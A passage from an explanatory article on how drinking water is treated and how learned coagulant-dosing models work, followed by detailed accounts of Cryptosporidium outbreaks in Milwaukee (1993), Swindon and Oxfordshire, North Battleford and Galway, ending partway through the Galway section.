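# Waterborne outbreaks and treatment failures: lessons for automated drinking water treatment

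## How drinking water is treated, tested and controlled

Drinking water treatment makes water from a river, lake or aquifer safe to drink. A utility passes the water through a series of physical and chemical steps, checks it against legal standards, and pipes it to homes, usually with a little disinfectant left in it. Rich countries have done this successfully for about a century, but treatment there has still failed repeatedly, in towns that had a plant, written standards and a regulator. These failures have given people gut infections and exposed them to lead or excessive doses of treatment chemicals. Some utilities now let software trained on past plant data choose chemical doses. Whether such software would have prevented the earlier failures depends on what each part of a plant does and what the plant's instruments can detect.

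### The two kinds of pathogen

Most of the organisms that make tap water dangerous come from human or animal faeces. They include bacteria such as *Campylobacter* and the harmful strains of *E. coli*. Chlorine kills these bacteria within minutes at the doses utilities normally use, so an outbreak of bacterial disease usually means that the chlorine was missing or that something else in the water used it up first.

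Chlorine alone gives no real protection against *Cryptosporidium*, however carefully a utility doses it. This single-celled parasite travels through water as an oocyst, a capsule with a thick wall that chlorine barely penetrates. A plant has to remove oocysts physically or damage them with ultraviolet light or ozone. Chlorine does work on *Giardia*, another parasite, but slowly.

### From source to tap

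River and lake water contains clay, plant matter and material that storms wash off fields. Groundwater from a deep, well-protected aquifer contains much less of these, so some utilities only chlorinate it or do not treat it at all.

Coagulation is the first main step in treating surface water. Clay particles and oocysts mostly carry a negative charge, so they repel each other and stay suspended. A coagulant such as alum or polyaluminium chloride neutralises the charge. Slow stirring then lets the particles collide and clump into flocs, which sink in a settling basin. Too little coagulant leaves fine particles in the water, and too much can also interfere with clumping. Coagulation also removes some dissolved organic matter, but it removes little nitrate or salt, and many oocysts get through.

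Engineers express how many pathogens get through a treatment step as log removal. If a pathogen's concentration is C₁ before the step and C₂ after it, the log removal is log₁₀(C₁/C₂), so 1-log leaves one organism in ten and 3-log leaves one in a thousand. Health Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality* give the example of source water with 13 oocysts per 100 litres. After 3-log treatment, 0.013 remain per 100 litres, or one in about 7,700 litres, which meets the Canadian health target. If the same plant achieved only 1-log, one would remain in every 77 litres. Many Canadian rivers and lakes contain more oocysts than this example, and their water needs more than 3-log treatment.

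The log reductions of successive steps add up, so 3-log from filtration and 2-log from ultraviolet light make 5-log, provided that one fault cannot disable both. This is the idea behind multiple barriers. In a review that Health Canada cites, coagulation and settling alone averaged 1.6-log for *Cryptosporidium*, but the range was 0.4 to 3.7, so the average is a poor guide to what a given plant achieves on a given day.

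Filtration follows, usually through a deep bed of sand or similar grains. An oocyst is far smaller than the gaps between the grains, and the bed catches it mainly because coagulation has made it sticky or bound it into a floc. A mechanically sound filter can therefore still fail when the coagulant dose is wrong. Near its best, a granular filter removes 3-log or more of *Cryptosporidium*. It performs worse just after a backwash, the reversed flow that flushes out trapped dirt, and again towards the end of a run, when the bed is full.

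No instrument counts oocysts in the water as it leaves a filter, so operators use turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, as a surrogate they can measure quickly. A turbidity meter shines light through the water and measures how much scatters sideways, in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). People begin to see cloudiness at about 4 NTU, and water from a good filter is far below that. WHO's *Water Quality and Health* (2017), a technical brief for regulators and suppliers, sets a target of 0.3 NTU or less in 95% of each month's measurements of filtered water, with none above 1 NTU. According to the brief, that performance is consistent with 2.5- to 3-log removal of *Cryptosporidium*.

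Turbidity is a useful but imprecise surrogate for pathogen removal. WHO acknowledges that pathogens have not been shown to fall in direct proportion to turbidity. Health Canada describes experiments at the end of filter runs in which oocyst removal worsened by several log units when particle counts had only begun to rise and turbidity had not always changed. A rise in filtered turbidity is therefore a good reason to act, but steady turbidity is weaker evidence that the filter is still removing pathogens.

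Disinfection comes after filtration because particles shield microbes and consume disinfectant. Organic matter, ammonia and dissolved iron all react with chlorine, and the amount they use up is the chlorine demand. The chlorine residual is what remains after a stated time. If a pump adds 2 mg/L of chlorine and the demand is 1.5 mg/L, the residual is 0.5 mg/L. If dirty water then raises the demand to 2.5 mg/L, the residual falls to zero even though the dose is unchanged, so the problem can be detected only by measuring the residual.

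The usual measure of disinfection is CT, the residual concentration C in mg/L multiplied by the contact time T in minutes. Engineers measure C at the outlet of the contact tank, where the residual is lowest, and set T to a time that 90% of the water meets or exceeds, because some water always passes through the tank faster than the rest. According to Health Canada's tables, 3-log inactivation of *Giardia* with free chlorine requires a CT of 67 mg·min/L at 20°C and 179 at 5°C. With a residual of 1 mg/L, that takes a little over an hour in warm water and about three hours in cold. *Cryptosporidium* needs a CT 5 to 200 times higher than *Giardia*, depending on the disinfectant, and chlorine is among the least effective. At the top of that range, the same residual would need more than nine days in warm water. Raising the dose to shorten this time would ruin the taste and form harmful by-products,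 because chlorine reacts with organic matter. Ultraviolet light inactivates the parasite at modest doses but leaves no residual to protect the water in the pipes, so utilities that use it generally add chlorine too.

The last step, corrosion control, takes effect in the pipes outside the plant. Water can leave the plant free of lead and pick it up from lead service lines, solder and brass fittings on the way to a tap. To slow this, a utility adjusts the water's pH and alkalinity, or adds orthophosphate, which helps a poorly soluble mineral layer form inside the pipe. The layer builds slowly, and a change in the water's chemistry can dissolve or dislodge it. The plant's turbidity and chlorine meters can't detect any of this, so someone has to take samples at people's taps.

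To meet legal standards, utilities send periodic samples to a laboratory, most often to test for *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. Growing the bacteria takes about a day, so people have usually drunk the water by the time a bad result arrives. Continuous meters for turbidity, chlorine and pH respond within minutes, but they measure only indirect signs of whether the water is safe.

### How operators and machines share control

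In the simplest arrangement, an operator picks a setpoint, such as a coagulant dose in milligrams per litre, and the pump holds it until somebody changes it. Operators choose the setpoint using experience and the jar test, which imitates the plant's treatment process on a small scale. *Random Forest Model for Optimizing Coagulant Doses in Drinking Water Treatment* (Gonzales Medina, Carlos Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) describes the test used at a plant in Arequipa, Peru. Technicians add coagulant to two-litre jars of raw water, stir fast, stir slowly for half an hour, and let the flocs settle for another half hour. The test takes about 70 minutes, during which the water in a flooding river can change considerably.

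In feedback control, an instrument measures the result, and a controller compares it with the target and adjusts the dose automatically. This suits chlorine well, since an analyser can measure the residual soon after the chlorine is added. It also corrects for causes nobody has identified, because the dose rises whenever the residual drops. Feedback control suits coagulation less well because water may spend hours in the settling basin. By the time a meter shows that the dose was wrong, hours' worth of badly treated water is already on its way to the filters.

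Feedforward control adjusts treatment based on the raw water, before the treated water is measured. The simplest form is flow pacing, in which the dosing pump speeds up in proportion to the flow so that each litre gets the same dose. A more complex version uses a formula or lookup table to raise the dose when raw-water turbidity rises. Feedforward is fast, but its accuracy depends on the formula, and on its own it doesn't check whether the treated water is clean. Many plants use feedforward to set the dose and feedback to fine-tune it.

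Both kinds of control use small industrial computers on the equipment and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system above them. At the water utility of Guelph, Ontario, SCADA runs unattended sites, logs readings, shows operators the state of the plant, raises alarms and triggers automatic responses such as a higher chlorine dose or a shutdown (Nasby, 2019, *SCADA Current Trends & Opportunities*). Ontario's rules require the chlorine residual to be logged every five minutes.

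An alarm alerts a person to something that needs a timely response. It has no effect if nobody is there or if the operator has learned to ignore it. Nasby recommends that utilities keep a register recording, for every alarm, what happens if the operator ignores it, what the operator should do, and how long the operator has to do it. If nobody can provide this information for an alarm, it probably should not exist.

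An interlock is a fixed rule or device that automatically stops equipment when a stated condition occurs. For example, a flow switch can cut power to the chemical pump if water stops flowing past the dosing point. The logic is crude, and anyone can test it by closing a valve. It works only if an engineer foresaw the condition and the flow switch is working. Nasby lists spending too little time working out when alarms and interlocks should act as a common fault in SCADA design.

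### What a dose-prediction model does

Most learned dosing systems are a form of feedforward control. The formula for how the dose should depend on the raw water is fitted by a computer to past records rather than written by an engineer.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes a model based on 8,303 hourly records from 2020 at a Korean plant that treats about 200,000 cubic metres of river or lake water a day. The model predicts the coagulant dose for the current hour from six inputs: the raw water's temperature, turbidity, pH, electrical conductivity and colour, and the average coagulant dose over the previous day. It was trained to match the doses the plant had actually applied.

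In its simplest, linear version the fitted formula is, in the study's own dose units:

dose now = 0.380 + 0.828 × (previous day's dose) + 0.00095 × (turbidity) − 0.026 × (pH) + small terms for temperature, conductivity and colour

The second term, for turbidity, has little effect on the predicted dose. If turbidity jumped from 5 to 100 NTU, roughly the worst the plant saw that year, the term would raise the dose by only 0.09, when the plant's average dose was 0.8 in January and 2.2 in August. Most of the prediction comes from the previous day's dose. The study gives two reasons: aluminium compounds linger in the basins for hours, and operators tend to revise the dose about once a day, so one day resembles the next. Because of the second reason, the model has partly learned the operators' routine. More elaborate versions, which add squares and products of the inputs, match the recorded doses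 more closely, but they are still built to predict those doses.

That choice of target matters more than the choice of algorithm. A model that matched its target perfectly would reproduce what operators did, including any habit of dosing too much for safety or reacting late to a storm. Its training data did not include how clear the water was after settling, though the study proposes adding settled and filtered turbidity in future work. *BATNet* (Liu, Liu and Dong, 2026) uses a much larger neural network on records from plants in Shanghai and Suzhou. It starts from an engineer's formula and trains the network to predict the gap between the formula's dose and the recorded dose, so it also treats the recorded dose as correct.

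Other designs are trained on treatment results. Carollo, an engineering firm, tested models that predict treated-water quality from the raw water and a proposed dose, and also models that work backwards from a quality target to a dose. The Arequipa model is the first kind. Gonzales Medina and colleagues trained it on 2,556 jar tests, each of which paired a dose with the turbidity it produced. They intend it for raw water below 150 NTU, because the records held few examples above that. The plant's river reaches 500 to 3,600 NTU in January and February, when choosing a dose is hardest, so the model is least useful in those months.

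The Arequipa model is advisory. It displays a dosing curve on a screen, and an operator decides the dose. In a closed-loop system, the model's output goes straight to the pump. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes a closed-loop system built by K-water, South Korea's state water corporation. The software reads temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity, and sorts the raw water into one of ten types, such as heavy rain or excess algae. It then doses automatically using a model suited to that type, and adjusts the dose using measured water quality. It repeats its analysis every one to five minutes, whereas K-water says an operator takes more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The faster response is useful, but closed-loop dosing removes the operator's check on the model's output, leaving only the plant's limits, alarms and interlocks to stop a wrong dose.

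### How far plants use learned systems

South Korea has gone furthest in automating drinking water treatment. The American Water Works Association reported, after its leaders visited K-water's plant in Hwaseong, that software runs the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration there. Notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in setting the chemical doses at Hwaseong as minimal, although the plant still employs 25 people. Shin presents the system as established at all 43 of K-water's large regional plants, but Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, treats the savings from extending the model to 43 plants as a projection. K-water may well have installed the system at plants that do not yet run it unattended, and nearly all the public detail comes from K-water or from organisations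 promoting its work. Cities are also adopting AI. Daejeon scheduled full operation of automatic AI coagulant dosing at one plant from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*, and Busan aims to finish a plant with AI infrastructure in 2029.

American utilities are much further behind. AWWA's *State of the Water Industry Report* (2026) describes them as "cautiously exploring" AI and particularly worried about cybersecurity. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of only 100 professionals, found adoption "almost nonexistent", though it covered equipment maintenance rather than dosing. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) reported that 12 of 49 large American utilities had used AI, but only in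 trials or partial applications. There has been plenty of research, however. Chowdhury (2025), in *Machine Learning (ML) Applications in Water Treatment*, counted at least 91 studies since 1997, 41 of them on coagulation.

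## Coagulation and filtration: Milwaukee, 1993

Coagulation, the subject of 41 of those studies, went wrong in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in the spring of 1993. *Cryptosporidium* got through one of the city's two treatment plants and caused the largest documented outbreak of waterborne disease in the United States. Nothing in the plant had visibly broken, and its water met the standards then in force.

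### Why a wrong dose lets oocysts through

An oocyst is only 3 to 6 micrometres across, according to *Public Water Supply Contamination* (Marsh, 2023), so a sand bed depends on coagulation to make it stick to the grains. With too little coagulant, the oocyst keeps its negative charge and the sand grains, which are also negative, repel it. Too much coagulant can be as bad, because the surplus gives particles a positive charge and they repel one another. An operator who adds more coagulant when the water looks cloudy may therefore correct the fault or make it worse.

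The cloudiness of raw water is a poor guide to how much coagulant it needs, because dissolved organic matter usually uses up far more coagulant than particles do. According to the Pacific Northwest section of the American Water Works Association (PNWS-AWWA, 2023), the particles in water of about 10 NTU carry roughly 5 microequivalents of negative charge per litre, while organic matter at 3 mg/L of carbon carries 30 to 300. Fairly clear water that is rich in organic matter can therefore need more coagulant than muddy water.

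### The southern plant in March and April

Both Milwaukee plants draw on Lake Michigan, and either could supply the whole city alone. In September 1992 both changed their coagulant from alum to polyaluminium chloride. Three of the outbreak's investigators, Jeffrey Davis, William Mac Kenzie and David Addiss, explain in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* that alum lowers the pH of water, and the city feared this would dissolve lead and copper from its old pipes. The fear was reasonable. Milwaukee Water Works' *Water Quality Assurances in Milwaukee* acknowledges that the city's tap water did not meet federal lead requirements in 1993. But the change left operators with about six months' experience of the new chemical before the outbreak, none of it during a spring thaw.

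A deep snowpack melted quickly that year, and the runoff carried more organic matter than usual. Rainfall between 21 March and 20 April exceeded the previous record for the period by 30%. Milwaukee's sewers overflowed, and sewage that had been disinfected but not fully treated ran into the harbour. Unusual northeasterly winds probably pushed this water towards the southern plant's intake.

From January 1983 to January 1993, the turbidity of the southern plant's treated water never exceeded 0.4 NTU. In February and early March 1993 it stayed at or below 0.25 NTU. It rose to 0.35 NTU on 18 March, and from 23 March to 1 April the highest reading each day was at least 0.45 NTU. Operators adjusted the dose of polyaluminium chloride, but turbidity peaked at 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March. It had fallen markedly by 1 April. The plant nevertheless went back to alum on 2 April, and on 5 April turbidity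 jumped to 1.5 NTU. The city closed the plant on 7 April according to the National Academies account, but on 9 April according to the original paper, *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (Mac Kenzie et al., 1994).

The new coagulant alone does not explain this, because the northern plant had made the same change and its treated water stayed at or below 0.45 NTU throughout. The southern plant's last peak also came after it had returned to the coagulant its staff knew. Marsh attributes the difficulty of finding the right dose to fast-changing lake water, slow sampling and the plant's limited experience with polyaluminium chloride. That explanation fits the sequence of events better than a defect in the chemical does.

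The investigators also found that the treated water's turbidity did not correlate with the raw water's turbidity or temperature. Operators therefore could not have predicted the danger from those two measurements, and a model trained to set the coagulant dose from them would have had the same trouble. Organic matter from the snowmelt may have been using up the coagulant. This explanation is plausible, but the investigators published no measurements of organic matter to test it.

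To save on chemicals, operators routinely sent the dirty water from backwashing the filters to the plant's inlet instead of to a sewer, which added oocysts that the filters had caught to the incoming load. If settling removes a fraction *s* of the oocysts on each pass, and the filters catch nearly all the rest and backwashing returns them, the load entering the plant builds up to roughly 1/*s* times what the lake supplies. With settling at the 1.6-log average that Health Canada cites, *s* is 0.975 and recycling adds less than 3%. At 0.4-log, the bottom of Health Canada's range, *s* is 0.6 and the load rises by two-thirds. Recycling was therefore probably a minor risk while coagulation worked and a larger one once it failed. Backwash also arrives in bursts, so the load would at times be higher than these averages.

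### Warnings that nobody acted on

Staff measured the turbidity of treated water every eight hours, the minimum the authorities required. The plant had continuous turbidity monitors, but they were not in operation (Haycock, 2025, *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water*, citing the 1994 paper). A streaming-current monitor was also not in use because it had been installed incorrectly.

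A streaming-current monitor measures the electrical charge left on particles after the coagulant goes in. In the usual design, a piston moves up and down in a narrow cylinder of sampled water. Particles cling to the walls, and the moving water drags the loosely held ions around them back and forth, producing a small current. While the reading is strongly negative, the particles still repel one another and need more coagulant, but as it nears zero they become ready to clump. Edney, in *Introduction to the Theory of the Streaming Current Meter*, calls it the only online instrument that can measure this charge for feedback control of the dose. It responds within minutes, so operators don't have to wait for water to settle. It was arguably the most useful instrument in the plant for operators learning to use an unfamiliar coagulant.

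Still, a shortage of data was not the main problem. On each of the ten days from 23 March to 1 April, at least one eight-hourly reading was higher than any in the decade to January 1993. Operators evidently noticed, since they changed the dose. But they did not shut the plant, even though the northern plant could have taken over the supply.

They had little formal reason to. Before the outbreak, people in the industry generally treated turbidity as a matter of appearance, not as a sign that parasites might be getting through. Milwaukee Water Works gives the legal limit of the time as 5.0 NTU, about three times the worst reading. Samples of treated water also tested negative for coliforms, the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, but chlorine kills these, so the results did not rule out *Cryptosporidium*. An engineer from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later inspected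 both plants and concluded that they had met state and federal standards.

Customer complaints to the waterworks also rose markedly before anyone recognised the outbreak. There was no system for analysing them, and the investigators thought one might have drawn attention to the turbidity. Customers phoned the treatment plants directly, and the waterworks had minimal contact with the city's health department.

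Even a quick response to turbidity would have come too late for some people. More residents than expected fell ill before 23 March, which suggests that oocysts were passing through the filters before the sharp rise in turbidity. Earlier, people in England had caught the parasite from filtered water that stayed below 0.5 NTU.

### How investigators identified the plant

On Monday 5 April, the health department began receiving reports that many people were missing work and school because of diarrhoea. One hospital had tested more than 200 people for intestinal bacteria over the weekend, found none and run out of culture medium. Fourteen local laboratories had run only 42 tests for *Cryptosporidium* since 1 March, nearly all on patients with HIV.

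The head of the health department's laboratory asked the waterworks for its records and saw the turbidity spikes. After talking to state officials, he had some of the stool samples tested again, this time for parasites. By late afternoon on 7 April, laboratories had found *Cryptosporidium* in eight adults, and the mayor told residents that evening to boil their water. Mac Kenzie recalled in Healio's *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukees water supply caused widespread illness* (2012) that waterworks officials were not very forthcoming at first, which may have slowed the inquiry.

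Nursing homes gave the investigators their quickest test of whether the southern plant was responsible. Residents rarely leave, so their water comes from a known source, and staff already kept daily records of diarrhoea. In the homes supplied mainly by the southern plant, diarrhoea peaked between 1 and 6 April. It stayed at its usual level throughout March and April in the nine homes on northern water, and did not increase in a southern home with its own well. The team then tested stools from residents with diarrhoea and found the parasite in 35 of 69 southern samples and none of 12 northern ones. The daily records are some of the best evidence from the outbreak because staff made them as residents fell ill, before the newspapers blamed the water.

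The team telephoned 840 randomly chosen households in Milwaukee and four neighbouring counties to estimate the scale of the outbreak, and 73% responded. Of the 1,663 people covered, 436 (26%) reportedly had watery diarrhoea between 1 March and 28 April. The rate was 52% in homes supplied mainly by the southern plant, 35% where the two supplies mixed and 26% in homes supplied mainly by the northern plant.

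That last figure is hard to reconcile with the nursing home data, which showed no extra illness among northern residents. Commuting could explain some of the difference. Many working adults travelled into the south of the city and drank the water there, and people in their thirties had the highest rate in the survey. People may also have over-reported illness after hearing about the outbreak.

Investigators dated the contamination using short-term visitors, because their arrival dates were close to their dates of infection. They found 94 people who had visited the area once, without other members of their household, stayed less than 48 hours and later fallen ill. Laboratories had confirmed the infection in 54 of them, and the other 40 had matching symptoms. The visitors arrived on 13 consecutive days, from 24 March to 5 April, and their symptoms began a median of seven days later. Only 5%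 of the 74 people who shared the visitors' homes developed watery diarrhoea, so the illness did not spread easily within households.

### How many oocysts people drank

*The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* used turbidity in its analysis because nobody was testing Milwaukee's tap water for *Cryptosporidium* at the time. The only direct measurements come from large blocks of ice that a manufacturer in southern Milwaukee had made for sculpture and kept after finding visible impurities in them. Investigators melted blocks from two days, passed the water through fine membrane filters, and counted 13.2 oocysts per 100 litres in ice from 25 March and 6.7 in ice from 9 April.

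The ill visitors had drunk a median of 0.47 litres (16 US fluid ounces) of tap water. At 13.2 oocysts per 100 litres, that amount would contain an average of 0.06 oocysts, so only about one such drink in 16 would contain any. In volunteer studies, the dose of *C. parvum* that infected half of healthy adults was 132 oocysts. A person would have to drink 1,000 litres of the melted ice to swallow that many. Later testing pointed to *C. hominis*, the human-adapted species, for which the corresponding estimate is as low as 10 oocysts, or 76 litres of melted ice.

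These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because a few people catch the infection from much less than the dose that infects half of a group. If each oocyst has the same independent chance of making someone ill, a dose of 10 oocysts that infects half of a group implies a chance of about 7% per oocyst. Someone who drank a litre a day for all 13 days would have swallowed 1.7 oocysts and had about an 11% chance of illness, still far below the 52% reported from homes on southern water.

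The ice counts are therefore probably too low. Freezing breaks oocysts open, which leaves fewer to count. The first blocks also predate the turbidity peaks of 28 and 30 March, and no ice survived from those days. The real concentration may have been many times higher, but nobody can now determine by how much.

### How many people fell ill

The investigators applied the 26% from the telephone survey to the population of the five counties, subtracted a background rate of 0.5%, and estimated that the outbreak had caused watery diarrhoea in 403,000 people. Laboratories confirmed only 739 cases. Most people with diarrhoea never give a stool sample, and *Cryptosporidiosis in children during a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin* reports that the tests of the time were insensitive, particularly early in the illness.

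The strongest challenge to the estimate comes from England. *A community survey of self-reported gastroenteritis undertaken during an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis* (Hunter and Syed, 2002) reports on household questionnaires covering 1,613 people in four towns affected by a waterborne *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in 1999 and four nearby towns with a different water supply. Diarrhoea was about as common in the unaffected towns (14%) as in the affected ones (13%). In the unaffected towns, people who drank tap water reported more diarrhoea than those who did not, even though their water was not implicated. The most likely explanation is recall bias, in which people who have heard about an outbreak remember more illness and connect it with the water. The Milwaukee method would have put the English outbreak at about 150,000 cases.

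Hunter and Syed also consider the 0.5% background rate far too low. A British study had found that 6.7% of people report diarrhoea in an ordinary month. Over the two months of the Milwaukee survey, that rate would account for about 13 of the 26 percentage points, roughly halving the estimate. This correction is probably too large, because the Milwaukee interviewers asked only about watery diarrhoea. Hunter and Syed's earlier paper, *Community surveys of self-reported diarrhoea can dramatically overestimate the size of outbreaks* (2001), put the true size at 1% to 10% of the Milwaukee figure, or roughly 4,000 to 40,000 people.

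Blood samples show that infection, at least, was very widespread. For *Cryptosporidium parvum-specific antibody responses among children residing in Milwaukee* (2001), McDonald, Mac Kenzie and colleagues tested blood that clinics had taken from children for routine lead tests between March and May 1993. The share of southern Milwaukee children with antibodies to the parasite rose from 7% before the outbreak to about 80% after it. However, many of these children had no symptoms, and Hunter and Syed reply that the link between infection, antibodies and illness is still unclear, especially in adults.

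The antibody results therefore can't confirm the figure of 403,000, which counts people who fell ill. But the low end of Hunter and Syed's range, 4,000, is hard to believe too. If it were right, laboratories would have confirmed nearly one case in five, even though their tests were insensitive and doctors seldom ordered them before 7 April. At least tens of thousands of people probably fell ill, and the total may have been well below 403,000.

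Estimates of deaths vary less than estimates of cases. Hoxie, Davis and colleagues (1997), in *Cryptosporidiosis-associated mortality following a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, found cryptosporidiosis on 54 death certificates from the two years after the outbreak, against four from the two years before. AIDS was the underlying cause in 85% of the 54. In the first six months after the outbreak, there were also 19 more AIDS deaths without cryptosporidiosis on the certificate than expected from earlier trends. The usual total of 69 deaths appears to be the 50 extra certificates plus these 19, and accounts that give "at least 50" seem to leave out the 19. Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003), in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, estimated the cost of medical care and lost work at $96.2 million, a figure that depends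 partly on the disputed number of cases.

The source of the oocysts remains unknown. Cattle were suspected first, and city officials had found a slaughterhouse drain wrongly connected to a storm sewer, which workers cleared of waste in early March. But genetic tests suggested a human source. Oocysts from four patients belonged to a type then known only in humans, and they did not infect calves or mice. Four patients are a very small sample of such a large outbreak, but a human source would fit with the sewer overflows near the intake. It would also mean that the outbreak could sustain itself, because infected residents passed billions of oocysts into sewers that were overflowing into the city's water source.

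### What the city changed

The waterworks put a continuous turbidity monitor on every filter, with an alarm and an automatic shutdown at 0.3 NTU. A reading like the 0.35 NTU of 18 March, twenty days before the boil-water notice, would now shut down a filter. Staff reinstalled the streaming-current monitor, and the plants began sending backwash water to the sewer. The waterworks and the health department set up a joint council to share data. From 2003 the waterworks also required its operators to hold a certificate.

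Between 1993 and 1998 the city spent $89 million on larger works at its plants, slightly less than the estimated cost of the outbreak. It rebuilt the filters, moved the southern intake 4,200 feet further out, away from the harbour's pollution, and added ozone treatment at both plants. A new federal rule set limits on filtered turbidity that match the WHO target and required at least 2-log removal of *Cryptosporidium* from surface water supplied to 10,000 people or more.

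Milwaukee's median turbidity in 2012 was 0.04 NTU. Laboratories have found oocysts ten times in about 900 samples of treated water taken since the outbreak. The most recent detection was in 1999, the year after ozone treatment began. The routine test cannot distinguish live oocysts from dead ones.

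## Filter failures and missing filtration in Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom

Milwaukee's filters let *Cryptosporidium* through because staff could not find the right coagulant dose. The parasite has entered drinking water elsewhere in different ways. In Swindon and Oxfordshire in 1989, and in North Battleford, Saskatchewan, in 2001, more of the parasite reached the filters than they could remove. In 2007, Galway, Ireland, relied on a plant with no adequate barrier to the parasite. At Pitsford in 2008 and Brixham in 2024, both in England, oocysts entered the water after filtration.

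| Outbreak | What went wrong | First sign | Time until public advice | People ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swindon and Oxfordshire, 1989 | Too many oocysts for the filters | Extra positive stool tests by mid-January | About five weeks | 516 confirmed |
| North Battleford, 2001 | Poor settling after a repair | Poor settling from 20 March | 36 days | 5,800–7,100 estimated |
| Galway, 2007 | Inadequate treatment | Extra positive stool tests from late February | Two to three weeks | 242 or 304 confirmed |
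| Pitsford, 2008 | A rabbit in a tank at the plant | Oocysts in treated water on 24 June | Overnight | 22 or 23 confirmed |
| Brixham, 2024 | A damaged valve on a water main | Eight confirmed cases reported on 13 May | About 42 hours | 143 confirmed |

### Filters that could not cope

The Farmoor works in Oxfordshire treated Thames water in the usual way, with a coagulant, sand filters and chlorine. *An outbreak of waterborne cryptosporidiosis in Swindon and Oxfordshire* (Richardson, Frankenberg and colleagues, 1991) reports 516 confirmed cases between late December 1988 and late April 1989. The median illness lasted three weeks. Areas supplied only by Farmoor and the neighbouring Swinford works had 9.6 confirmed cases per 10,000 people, compared with 2.0 in areas on unaffected supplies.

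The investigators found no fault at the works, and its routine water quality readings were normal. But the water that had washed the filters contained up to 10,000 oocysts per litre. Farmoor let this water settle and returned it to the inlet, as Milwaukee later did. This was standard practice, which is probably why nobody called it a fault. On 19 February the treated water contained 0.66 oocysts per litre, five times the highest count from Milwaukee's ice. Richardson and colleagues suspected that heavy rain in November, after a mild season with livestock still out on the fields, had washed an unusually large number of oocysts into the river.

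Thames Water cleaned the filters intensively, changed how it disposed of the wash water and cleared sediment from its tanks. The share of tap samples containing oocysts fell from 34% in the two weeks after 20 February to 5% in the next two weeks. Richardson and colleagues thought these measures might have worked quickly. But new illnesses had peaked in early to mid-February, before the cleaning started, so the river may already have been getting cleaner.

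Patients gave the only warning of the Swindon outbreak, because nobody had been testing the water supply for *Cryptosporidium*. According to an answer in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, the tests were difficult and new, and no one anywhere had confirmed a link between the disease and a water supply until 1985. Swindon's laboratory usually found about ten infected children a year, but by the second week of January the number was clearly above normal, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989). The health authority contacted Thames Water on 14 February. Thames Water found oocysts on 20 February, and the authorities then advised boiling water for very young children and people with weak immune systems.

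The government appointed a group of experts under Sir John Badenoch to assess what this meant for other supplies. The group concluded in 1990 that a well-run conventional plant could apparently deal with the usual background level of oocysts, but could not be relied on to remove them all from heavily contaminated water (government summary in Hansard, 1990). It wanted less contamination of rivers, better disinfection methods and an outbreak plan for every area. It advised against routine testing of treated water for the time being, because the laboratory methods were still poor. The government accepted all 51 recommendations, according to *Responding to the risks from Cryptosporidium* (1998).

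How staff run a filter also affects how much gets through. According to a summary of filtration research published by Swim England, England's national body for swimming, up to half of the 2 to 5 micrometre particles that pass through a filter during a run do so just after backwashing, before the bed has settled. Starting the filter slowly reduces this by about 30%, and discarding or recycling the first water is much more effective. Stopping a filter partway through a run and restarting it without a backwash produces a similar burst of particles, and so can a sudden change in flow.

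The failure at North Battleford began in the treatment step before the filters. The city's plant used a solids contact unit, a tank that combines coagulation and settling. Water rises through a suspended layer of old floc, and fresh particles stick to it. In March 2001 staff emptied the unit and removed the sludge to repair a crack in the floor, finishing on the afternoon of 20 March. The Safe Drinking Water Foundation's *North Battleford Case Study* notes that this sort of repair should be done in February, before the ice breaks up and runoff reaches the river. The plant therefore had to rebuild its floc layer just as its raw water was likely to get worse.

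The unit did not settle solids properly after the restart, and particles broke through the filters (Jameson, Hung and colleagues, in *Cryptosporidium Outbreak (Water Treatment Failure)*). The plant kept supplying water. A turbidity reading between a settling tank and the filters can reveal this kind of fault within hours, but the authorities did not warn the public for 36 days. On 25 April, after laboratories had confirmed several infections, they issued a precautionary advisory and the province asked Health Canada to investigate.

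Health Canada later estimated that 5,800 to 7,100 people in the area fell ill, along with hundreds of visitors and others who had drunk the water, according to SaskToday's *A lesson from history*. About 50 went to hospital. Laboratories had confirmed only 66 cases by 7 May, so most of the people in the estimate never had a positive test, as in Milwaukee.

The city also drew its water a few kilometres downstream of its own sewage plant, The Western Producer's *Sask. to hold inquiry into bad water* reported. Infected residents could have been adding oocysts to the water that the failing drinking water plant was treating. Justice Robert Laing, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the city start building a new sewage plant downstream of the water intake by spring 2003. His March 2002 report made 28 recommendations. The first, according to the Government of Saskatchewan's *North Battleford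 Water Inquiry*, was that the province apply the same reporting criteria to all surface water plants.

CUPE, a union that defended the plant's operators, read the report as clearing them and blamed ageing equipment and a lack of resources. The union had reason to favour that reading. But even a skilled operator would have struggled with a recently emptied settling unit during the spring thaw, and scheduling the repair for a better time would have avoided much of the difficulty.

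### A plant without an adequate barrier

Galway had an outbreak without a breakdown at its old Terryland waterworks, which took water from Lough Corrib and could not reliably remove *Cryptosporidium*. Consultants had identified the inadequate treatment as early as 1998, according to The Irish Times' *Council and department criticised on handling of water crisis*. The city council rated the plant as very high risk two years before the outbreak. In The Irish Times' *EPA warns about infection threat to water supplies*, an official of Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency said the agency "wasn't surprised".

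The old plant supplied only about 30% of the city's population, but its water went into the same reservoir as a larger plant's, which put the whole city at risk (The Irish Times' *One in five public water systems faces contamination risk*). The larger plant's treatment could not affect oocysts that entered its water afterwards.

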